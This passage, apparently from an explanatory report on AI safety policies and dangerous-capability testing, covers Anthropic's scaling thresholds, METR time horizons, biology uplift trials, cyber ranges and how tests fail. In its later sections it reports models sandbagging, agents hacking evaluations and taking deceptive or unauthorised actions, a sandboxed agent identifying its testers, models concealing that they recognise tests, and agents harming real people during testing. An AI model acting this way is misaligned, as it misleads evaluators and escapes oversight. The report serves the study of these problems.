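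Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's study, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. In a document for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The choice of baseline could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a composite score used to rise by 10 points a year on average and by 12 in its best sustained period, and now rises by 20. The current rate is twice the average but only about 1.7 times the fastest earlier rate, and the policy requires the second comparison. METR noted that a slow stretch before late 2025 may have made the later acceleration look larger.

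Crossing the line would not have made Anthropic stop. Its plan for that level includes research into much stronger security, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and better internal attempts to defeat its safeguards. It also requires an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. These measures are useful, and several are worth taking well before anyone can tell whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1.

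### Do thresholds bind?

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, it replaced this commitment with two lists: measures it expects to take regardless of what other companies do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

Anthropic describes the reason as a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast development goes. The company that paused would also lose its chance to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence the rest of the industry. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

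The argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one. A company with a six-month lead can spend three of those months on safeguards and still be ahead. The policy partly allows for this. Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence of a significant lead with a model past the automated-research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises that if it has strong evidence that all relevant rivals can make such a case, it will match their safety measures, pausing if necessary.

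Both promises depend on knowing what other companies have built, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack that information. If every developer adopted the second promise, each could wait for the others to show strong safety measures first. Anthropic says it may still pause in other circumstances, but the company would decide that at the time.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the policy was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." On this reading, outsiders can use it to predict what Anthropic will probably do if it continues to care about safety, but not to hold the company to anything burdensome. The rewrite added requirements to publish regular risk reports and a set of safety goals. Mowshowitz considered these, and the requirement for senior approval of big advances, the most important parts.

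Other companies' policies had the same problem before 2026. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not specify who would make the final decision. Under several policies, companies would judge risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry at once. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite. Vague wording matters legally because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, and a developer that promises only to consider a step is unlikely to break its framework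 by not taking it.

Revisions raise a similar difficulty, because a company can use one to fix a bad threshold or to avoid an inconvenient one. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that the August risk report accepted that Anthropic's models might give such groups significant help, but found that they did not meet the new threshold.

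There is a good case for the new wording, because search engines and textbooks also help a skilled team, and the main obstacle in the threat model is a lack of specialists. But the models may have met the old threshold, and the change meant Anthropic did not have to treat them as having crossed a threshold. Outsiders could judge such revisions more easily if developers announced them before testing the next model and reported its results under both the old and new wordings. The August report partly did this by disclosing the possible help, which let its critics see the effect of the change.

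## Building, running and scoring a dangerous-capability test

A threshold such as "helps novices make known weapons" is useful only if somebody can test for it. Testers have to choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability, give the model tools and a fair chance to succeed, measure how skilled people do on the same tasks, and turn the results into a score. Each of these choices affects the score, so a percentage means little without an explanation of how the testers got it.

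### Choosing tasks

In 2023 METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could self-proliferate and handle problems along the way. They could not safely let a model try, so they wrote 12 smaller tasks that such a model would have to manage. One of the easiest was to find a password among a computer's files. They connected language models to tools to build four agents, which completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers warned that these results did not rule out self-proliferation by the next generation of models, and that fine-tuning the existing models might produce much better agents.

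*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) split long tasks into milestones, so that an agent that failed a task could still get credit for partial progress. The team tested the Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and reasoning about and changing their own setup. On some tasks, a human expert helped the agent when it got stuck, and the team measured that help in bits. For example, picking the best of eight proposed actions supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An agent that needs 3 bits of help is much closer to succeeding alone than one that needs 300. The team found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs.

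METR now draws its tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task must be self-contained, clearly specified and scorable by a program. A long task must also be hard to divide among people. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do it in an hour. Debugging a complicated system can be a long task, because each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

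These rules make a test fair and repeatable, but they exclude much of what makes real work difficult. Few jobs come with complete instructions, and many depend on other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Automatic checks can also miss problems, such as code that is too untidy for a colleague to use, and METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead.

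Safety also limits how realistic a test can be. To test whether a model could break into a hospital's computers, a tester can build an isolated copy of such a network and plant flaws in it. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government bodies from several countries tested agents for fraud and leaks of private data, using imitation tools that only simulated the actions an agent requested. The exercise measured how agents behaved rather than what they were able to do, so an agent passed a malicious task by refusing it.

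### Bringing out a model's best performance

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. METR first uses a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold (the program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output) and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. If testers adjusted the setup on the same tasks they reported results for, they could inflate the score without making the model better at new tasks.

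The number of attempts can greatly change a score. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of completing a task. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Which figure matters depends on the threat. A criminal trying to break into a computer finds out immediately when an attempt works and can ignore the failures, but a novice with ten different answers to a chemistry question may have no way to tell which is right.

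Attempts are rarely independent, though. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent has a 50% chance of success on each mixed task, it completes half of all the tasks with one attempt at each and about 67% with ten. If attempts were independent, with a 50% chance of success on every task, ten attempts at each would complete 99.9%.

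More computation can also improve an agent's performance. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) by having agents attack simulated computer networks. Raising an agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. The person running the agent needed no extra skill to get this gain. A test with a small token budget could therefore miss an ability that a richer attacker could get by paying for more tokens.

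Tools matter because a model that can run its own code can use the error messages to correct its mistakes, instead of having to be right the first time. Fine-tuning goes further by changing the model itself. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, because anyone who downloaded it could do the same. Even then it did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its High threshold in both areas. This is much stronger evidence than a test of the unmodified model would be, although a better-funded attacker might train it more effectively.

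Refusals also lower scores. Suppose a model would answer 70% of a set of virology questions correctly but refuses a fifth of them at random. If testers score refusals as zero, the model scores 56%. That is a reasonable measure of the product as people normally use it, but it understates what a copy could do if someone removed its safeguards. Developers can test a version trained without refusals, or at least report refusals separately.

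Elicitation cannot prove that no better method exists. Even with the best method, a few failures don't show that a model's success rate is low. If a model fails all of ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, the upper 95% confidence limit. If it fails all of 100, the limit is about 3%. A developer worried about an attack that needs to work only once may therefore need far more attempts than a normal benchmark uses.

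### Timing skilled people on the same tasks

A score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. METR therefore pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the completion times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow result than an ordinary average would. If three people finish in four, six and nine hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 4 × 6 × 9, or six hours.

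The people METR times know little about the project beforehand. Someone who had worked on the same program for years might finish much faster, so METR likens its human times to those of a new employee or a freelance contractor. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

The averages also leave out people who failed. If two more people had each given up on the six-hour task after ten hours, six hours would understate its difficulty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised models' time horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If the human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be too high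 or too low by a factor of 2.3.

### From task scores to a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 1/2. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so each doubling lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, whether from one hour to two or from four hours to eight.

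Suppose testers run an agent six times on each of six invented tasks and fit the curve to the results:

| Invented task | Human time | Successful runs | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a broken spreadsheet formula | 15 minutes | 6 of 6 | 97% |
| Repair a failing program test | 30 minutes | 5 of 6 | 89% |
| Add a search page to a website | 1 hour | 4 of 6 | 66% |
| Train a small image classifier | 2 hours | 2 of 6 | 34% |
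| Speed up a slow database | 4 hours | 1 of 6 | 11% |
| Move a program to another language | 8 hours | 0 of 6 | 3% |

The best fit has β = 1.37 and h = 85 minutes. This value of h falls between the one-hour task, which the agent usually completes, and the two-hour task, which it usually doesn't. For the one-hour task, log₂ 85 − log₂ 60 is about 0.5. Multiplying by 1.37 gives 0.69, so the predicted success rate is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.69), or about 66%. Each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by about four.

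To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8 and solve for t:

80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386 ÷ β)

With these figures, the 80% horizon is 42 minutes, half the 50% horizon. An agent with the same 50% horizon but a flatter curve (β = 0.6) would have an 80% horizon of only 17 minutes. The 80% figure is more useful for work in which mistakes have serious consequences. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

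METR estimates uncertainty with the bootstrap. It repeatedly resamples its results, allowing repeats, and refits the curve each time. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval. The interval is wide if the estimate depends heavily on a few tasks, but it doesn't measure whether those tasks resemble the dangerous work that the testers care about.

A time horizon describes an amount of human work, as a main author of the original study explained in a note for METR (2026), but people often misread it as how long an AI system can work alone. An agent may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours, because it types faster and looks up less. Horizons also vary by kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks and found horizons of only seconds to minutes in some domains, though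 these too seemed to be growing exponentially. Most of those benchmarks published only an overall percentage, so the estimates are rougher than those from METR's own tasks.

### The latest horizons, and why they are harder to measure

METR's estimates have risen quickly:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 50 minutes |
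| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (in METR's November 2026 update) | About a working week |

David Rein, a METR researcher, discussed the Opus 4.5 figure in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. She wrote that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the recent doubling time is roughly 3.6 months, according to METR's November update. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

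Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that the tests were becoming too easy for the models. In January, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks in its set from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. A month later, the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks.

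The invented example shows why. Suppose a better agent succeeds every time on the four shortest tasks, five times out of six on the four-hour task, and four times out of six on the eight-hour task. The fitted horizon is then about 10 hours. With five successes on the eight-hour task it would be 17 hours, and with six it would be about 110. Two extra successes increase the horizon elevenfold because the curve then crosses 50% far beyond the longest task, where there are no results to constrain it.

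Longer tasks would solve that problem, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. Asking three people to do each of 30 week-long tasks would take 3,600 hours, or nearly two years of one person's full-time work, and METR would still have no data on tasks lasting a month. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November update are therefore estimates. An expert might guess 40 hours for a task that would really take 80, and if all the estimates were too low by that factor, the horizon would be half what it should be.

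Such errors affect the horizon more than its growth rate. If every human time is half what it should be, every model's horizon is also halved, and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows with task length could distort the growth rate too. For example, if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, the measured trend could be too slow or too fast, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

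The shape of the curve relating human time to difficulty for AI is another source of doubt. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, then climbed almost in a straight line. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizon growth in the 2–30 minute range may have exaggerated how fast models were improving, but the flat part of the curve can't explain the jump from hours to a working week.

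A bigger problem for forecasting is that a program can score most of METR's tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, such as recreating an existing program. They were much weaker at work that needed strategic judgement. The November update added open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. None of the designs was useful to METR, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, whereas models had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. With so few judgement tasks, METR can't yet say how fast models are improving at them.

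Figures from inside AI companies suggest the same gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's data on real research work with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal figures at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google.

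The two sets of results are not fully comparable. Naam's estimates came from models' scores on a broader index of ability, not from running METR's tasks. An employee who knows the project may also need only 20 minutes for work that would take METR's contractors hours, which would make the internal horizon shorter even for an equally capable model. Still, a company deciding whether its models can replace research staff should give more weight to results on its own staff's work than to a benchmark of tidy programming tasks.

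### Uplift trials in biology

A model with a long time horizon might still give little help to a person trying to do something dangerous. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers measure it by comparing participants who can use a model with participants who have only the internet, preferably assigning people to the groups at random. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more determined.

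Early trials scored written work. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. Access raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but groups of 25 are too small to rule out a useful gain. In a study by the research organisation RAND the same year, small teams spent several weeks planning a hypothetical attack. The plans from teams with a language model were not significantly more viable than the others, but with only about a dozen teams, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

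Newer models gave more help. In a 2025 trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4, participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the 25% average of those with only the internet. Each group had only around ten people. Graders scored the written plans, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone could have carried one out.

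*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Participants could use several mid-2025 models together. Novices were 4.16 times more accurate with the models than with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

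The overall figure of 4.16 probably compares odds, not percentages, because the largest increase on any single set of questions was about fourfold. If so, a score of 10% would rise to about 32%, and one of 50% to about 81%. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 participants with science or engineering backgrounds. The other ten alternated between working with and without models. This controls for differences between people, but the group is so small that its results depend on very few of them.

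Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so many participants failed to get the best out of the models. A malicious user with more practice might do better. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. But no participant did laboratory work, so the study can't show whether a novice could.

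*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

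The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had expected 40.4% to succeed with models and 18.8% without. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

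The group with models did better on less demanding measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner and got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

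This result makes a more than 2.6-fold increase on a typical task unlikely for novices like these using mid-2025 models, but a doubling remains possible. The trial did not test people with more laboratory experience or better knowledge of how to use AI. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Leaving out these steps made the trial easier than a real attempt, but a model might have helped with some of them, so the omissions could bias the measured uplift in either direction.

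| Trial | Participants | What they did | Effect of having a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Answered written questions | +0.88 points of 10 for biologists, +0.25 for students; not significant |
| RAND, 2024 | About a dozen teams | Wrote plans | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Around ten per group | Wrote plans | 25% → 63% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 | Solved problems on a computer | 4.16 times more accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
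| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | Worked in a laboratory | Core tasks: 6.6% → 5.2%; typical task: 1.42 times as likely to succeed (0.74 to 2.62) |

The last two trials used models from the same period, so better models can't explain why one found a large effect and the other a small one. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. Models also gave clear step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Hands-on technique is hard to learn from text, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A developer who relied only on written tests would probably overestimate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory.

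Models can improve substantially before the results of such trials are published. Hong's participants finished in August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out, and the results appeared in February 2026. By then, METR's time-horizon estimate for the best model had risen from about two hours to 12. It is also becoming harder to compare people who use AI with people who don't. Hong's team blocked AI tools with firewalls, but four people in the internet group still reported occasional use. In its trials, METR (2026) found that many software developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures how much the agents help.

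### Attacks on simulated networks

Cybersecurity is easier to test directly because an agent can do the whole job on a computer. Many tests use short puzzles in which an agent has to exploit one flaw to find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must link many steps, as a real intruder would. An agent that solves individual puzzles may still fail on a range, because there it also has to decide where to go next and keep track of what it has learned.

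The AI Security Institute's 2026 study used two cyber ranges, a company network that took 32 steps to compromise fully and an industrial control system that took seven. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of the company attack, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

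In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole company attack in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A developer that had relied on the earlier failures to rule out the ability would have had only a couple of months' warning.

Neither range had active defenders, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. The results show that a model can take over a weakly defended network once given access, but not whether it could attack a well-defended one unnoticed. Defenders might make a large difference, because METR's *Progress Report* found that agents were weak at stealth and at anticipating an opponent's actions. A harder range would add people or software trying to detect the intruder, and would count a run as a failure if they shut it out.

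The simulated machines also need checking. The cybersecurity part of the international testing exercise, which the AI Security Institute led, examined how results varied with prompt wording and with bugs in the agents' virtual machines. Seah and colleagues treated such questions of method as the exercise's main purpose, ahead of ranking models. If a bug makes a target impossible to reach, every model will fail, and testers who don't read the records of the runs may wrongly conclude that the models are safe.

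## How capability tests go wrong

A model's score can be too low, making the model look safer than it is, if a bug makes a target unreachable, testers use the model badly, or the model holds back. The score can be too high if the model had seen the answers or found a way to cheat. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and an agent with real tools can do damage during one.

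### Scores that are too low

The usual sign of weak elicitation is a score that keeps rising as testers put in more effort. This happened when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents more tokens to attack simulated networks. Until the score levels off, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability. AISI also found in 2026 that raising token budgets changes how fast the best models appear to be improving.

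Sandbagging is when a model performs below its ability on a test, deliberately or because of training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways it could arise. A model might hold back for strategic reasons. A developer might try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only hide it. Training a model to stop refusing might lead it to quietly give bad answers instead. Someone could also train a model to fail safety tests on purpose.

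An ordinary model's true ability is unknown, so a low score could mean either sandbagging or real inability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password showed each model's full ability, which they then tried to recover by fine-tuning the model without the password.

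| What the testers had to train on | How much hidden ability came back |
|---|---|
| Good examples of long answers, such as programs | Most of it, often after a single example |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of it, after a few hundred examples |
| Answers from a mediocre model | More than the mediocre model's own ability, but often far short of the full amount |
| A way to score answers, but no good examples | Most of it if the model already succeeded fairly often, and little or none if it hardly ever did |

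Training a model on one subject usually unlocked the abilities it had hidden in others, even when each subject had its own password. Training it on a subject where it had hidden nothing did little to unlock them.

Fine-tuning works in these cases because the model still has the ability and has only learned a rule about when to use it. One correct program pushes the model strongly towards its better behaviour, because it contains hundreds of tokens, many of which the model would rarely produce while imitating a weak programmer. The correct answer to a four-option multiple-choice question gives a weaker push, because it carries at most two bits of information and a model that guesses will pick it a quarter of the time anyway.

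Reinforcement learning can only strengthen good answers that the model produces. One of the methods had the model attempt 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in all. If one attempt in 100 succeeds at the start, the first round yields about six good solutions to learn from. If one in a million succeeds, the whole run has a 97% chance of yielding none.

Fine-tuning is least reliable for testing abilities that exceed the testers' own. Suppose a model could plan a cyberattack better than any human expert. Nobody could write a training example as good as the model's best plan, and if people couldn't recognise a good plan either, they couldn't reward the model for producing one. Judges in RLHF have the same problem when they can't tell whether an answer is good.

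How a model came to hide an ability may affect how hard that ability is to recover. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models trained to hide an ability from the start needed two to four times as many fine-tuning examples to recover it as models that learned to hide it later. The study didn't cover developers who deliberately make a model resist fine-tuning.

### Telling a sandbagger from an honest failure

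Taylor and colleagues at AISI and two partner organisations ran a contest to see whether testers could detect sandbagging. One team trained five versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and a second team had to work out which versions were sandbagging. Two of them scored at least ten percentage points lower on some test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the first team could give any of the five odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the second team.

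In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, vary the prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly: they missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

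In the second phase, the testers had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 worked examples from a stronger model. This exposed the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. Probes had worked better than reading the models' answers, but the models' odd habits caused false positives.

Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example from the right test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. If a model's score rises from 45% to 70% after one example, it may have been sandbagging, or it may just have learned what kind of answer the testers wanted.

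When fine-tuning raises a model's score to 70%, a developer choosing safeguards doesn't need to know whether the earlier, lower score was deliberate, because the model can reach 70% either way. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers fine-tune models on the tested task as a precaution. The training examples have to match the test, since training on other tasks or training the model not to refuse did not work. The rise in the score isn't enough evidence to determine whether a model or its developer is being deceptive.

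These detection results are rough because the study had one team of investigators and ten models, including five from an easier practice round. Hidden abilities may also be easier to elicit from models that respond to a password than from models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals. On the other hand, a model that has to reason about when to hold back might reveal this in its written reasoning, and the models in this study didn't need to reason about it.

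### Answers seen in training

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 20% of the questions and can work out half of the rest. It scores 60% but would score only 50% on new questions of the same kind.

A gap between a model's scores on old and new questions is the clearest sign of contamination, but small tests may not reveal it. With 200 old questions and 100 new ones, chance alone would produce a gap of at least ten points about one time in ten. With 1,000 of each, it almost never would. Testers can prevent contamination by keeping questions private and writing new ones for each round. Developers can also search their training data for copies, but a search for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations.

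Memorised answers can make a model seem more dangerous than it is. Such overestimates lead to extra caution, but if they are common, developers may dismiss a high score that reflects a real ability. A model that has memorised a test may also recognise it as a test, which can change how it behaves.

### Cheating

Agents can also raise their scores by exploiting faults in the test. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR's *Progress Report* says that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. On hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive or unauthorised actions to finish the work or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

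Cheating made one model's time horizon almost impossible to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. The estimate depended on how METR scored those runs:

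| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the attempts with cheating are discarded.

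Counting cheating as failure is correct if the agent cheated because it couldn't do the task, but it makes the score too low if the agent could have done the work and took a shortcut. Counting cheating as success would be wrong for most purposes, though in a cybersecurity test the ability to find a flaw in the test may be worth knowing about. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide.

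METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of the best existing models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research. This conclusion is reasonable, but METR's own time-horizon test contributed little to it.

To detect cheating, testers have to read the records of runs, especially successful ones, or have another model search them. They can then fix the faulty tasks and run them again. Changing the instructions can also reduce cheating, but not always in the way testers expect. METR had found that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, cheated heavily on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a software engineer on a safety course reran one of the tasks and used a language model to detect cheating,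 which flagged all ten runs. Clarifying the instructions didn't help, but adding an instruction about the situation reduced the number to three. A cheating rate therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and METR notes that its own figures could depend on the wording.

### When a model recognises the test

The engineer who reran o3 also noticed signs that the model had detected it was in a test. Researchers usually measure this by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. The rate means little unless it is compared with the rate in real conversations. If such mentions appear in 40% of tests and 35% of real conversations, the model can barely distinguish between them.

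A low rate of mentioning tests is ambiguous, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models before release, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own report on the model acknowledged that it might be worse at recognising tests, or might notice them just as often and not mention it.

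Agents can learn a lot about their testers from a test environment. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, identified one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Test awareness is a bigger problem for tests of disposition than for tests of ability. Recognising a test can't give a model an ability it lacks. It could lead the model to deliberately underperform, but testers can try to recover the missing performance by fine-tuning. In a test of whether a model would steal from a company account if nobody were watching, however, a model that recognises the test can leave the money alone. Fine-tuning won't reveal what it would otherwise have done, because training a model to steal, or not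 to, changes the disposition the testers wanted to measure.

One remedy is to make tests more like ordinary use. OpenAI takes conversations users had with an earlier model and has the new model respond instead. Transformer reports that in about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". At that rate, a test with 100 tasks would miss the behaviour 78% of the time, and testers would need about 1,200 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Replaying old conversations also can't show how a model would respond to an opportunity that never came up in them.

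METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. However, catching obvious misbehaviour doesn't show that the same methods would catch a model that was careful to hide it. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Its stronger evidence was that OpenAI had avoided training the model on how its written reasoning looked, which gives a model less reason to conceal its intentions there.

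### When the test itself does harm

To find out the most a model can do, testers often turn off its safeguards and give it realistic tools. In July 2026, agents being tested at AISI used that freedom against real people.

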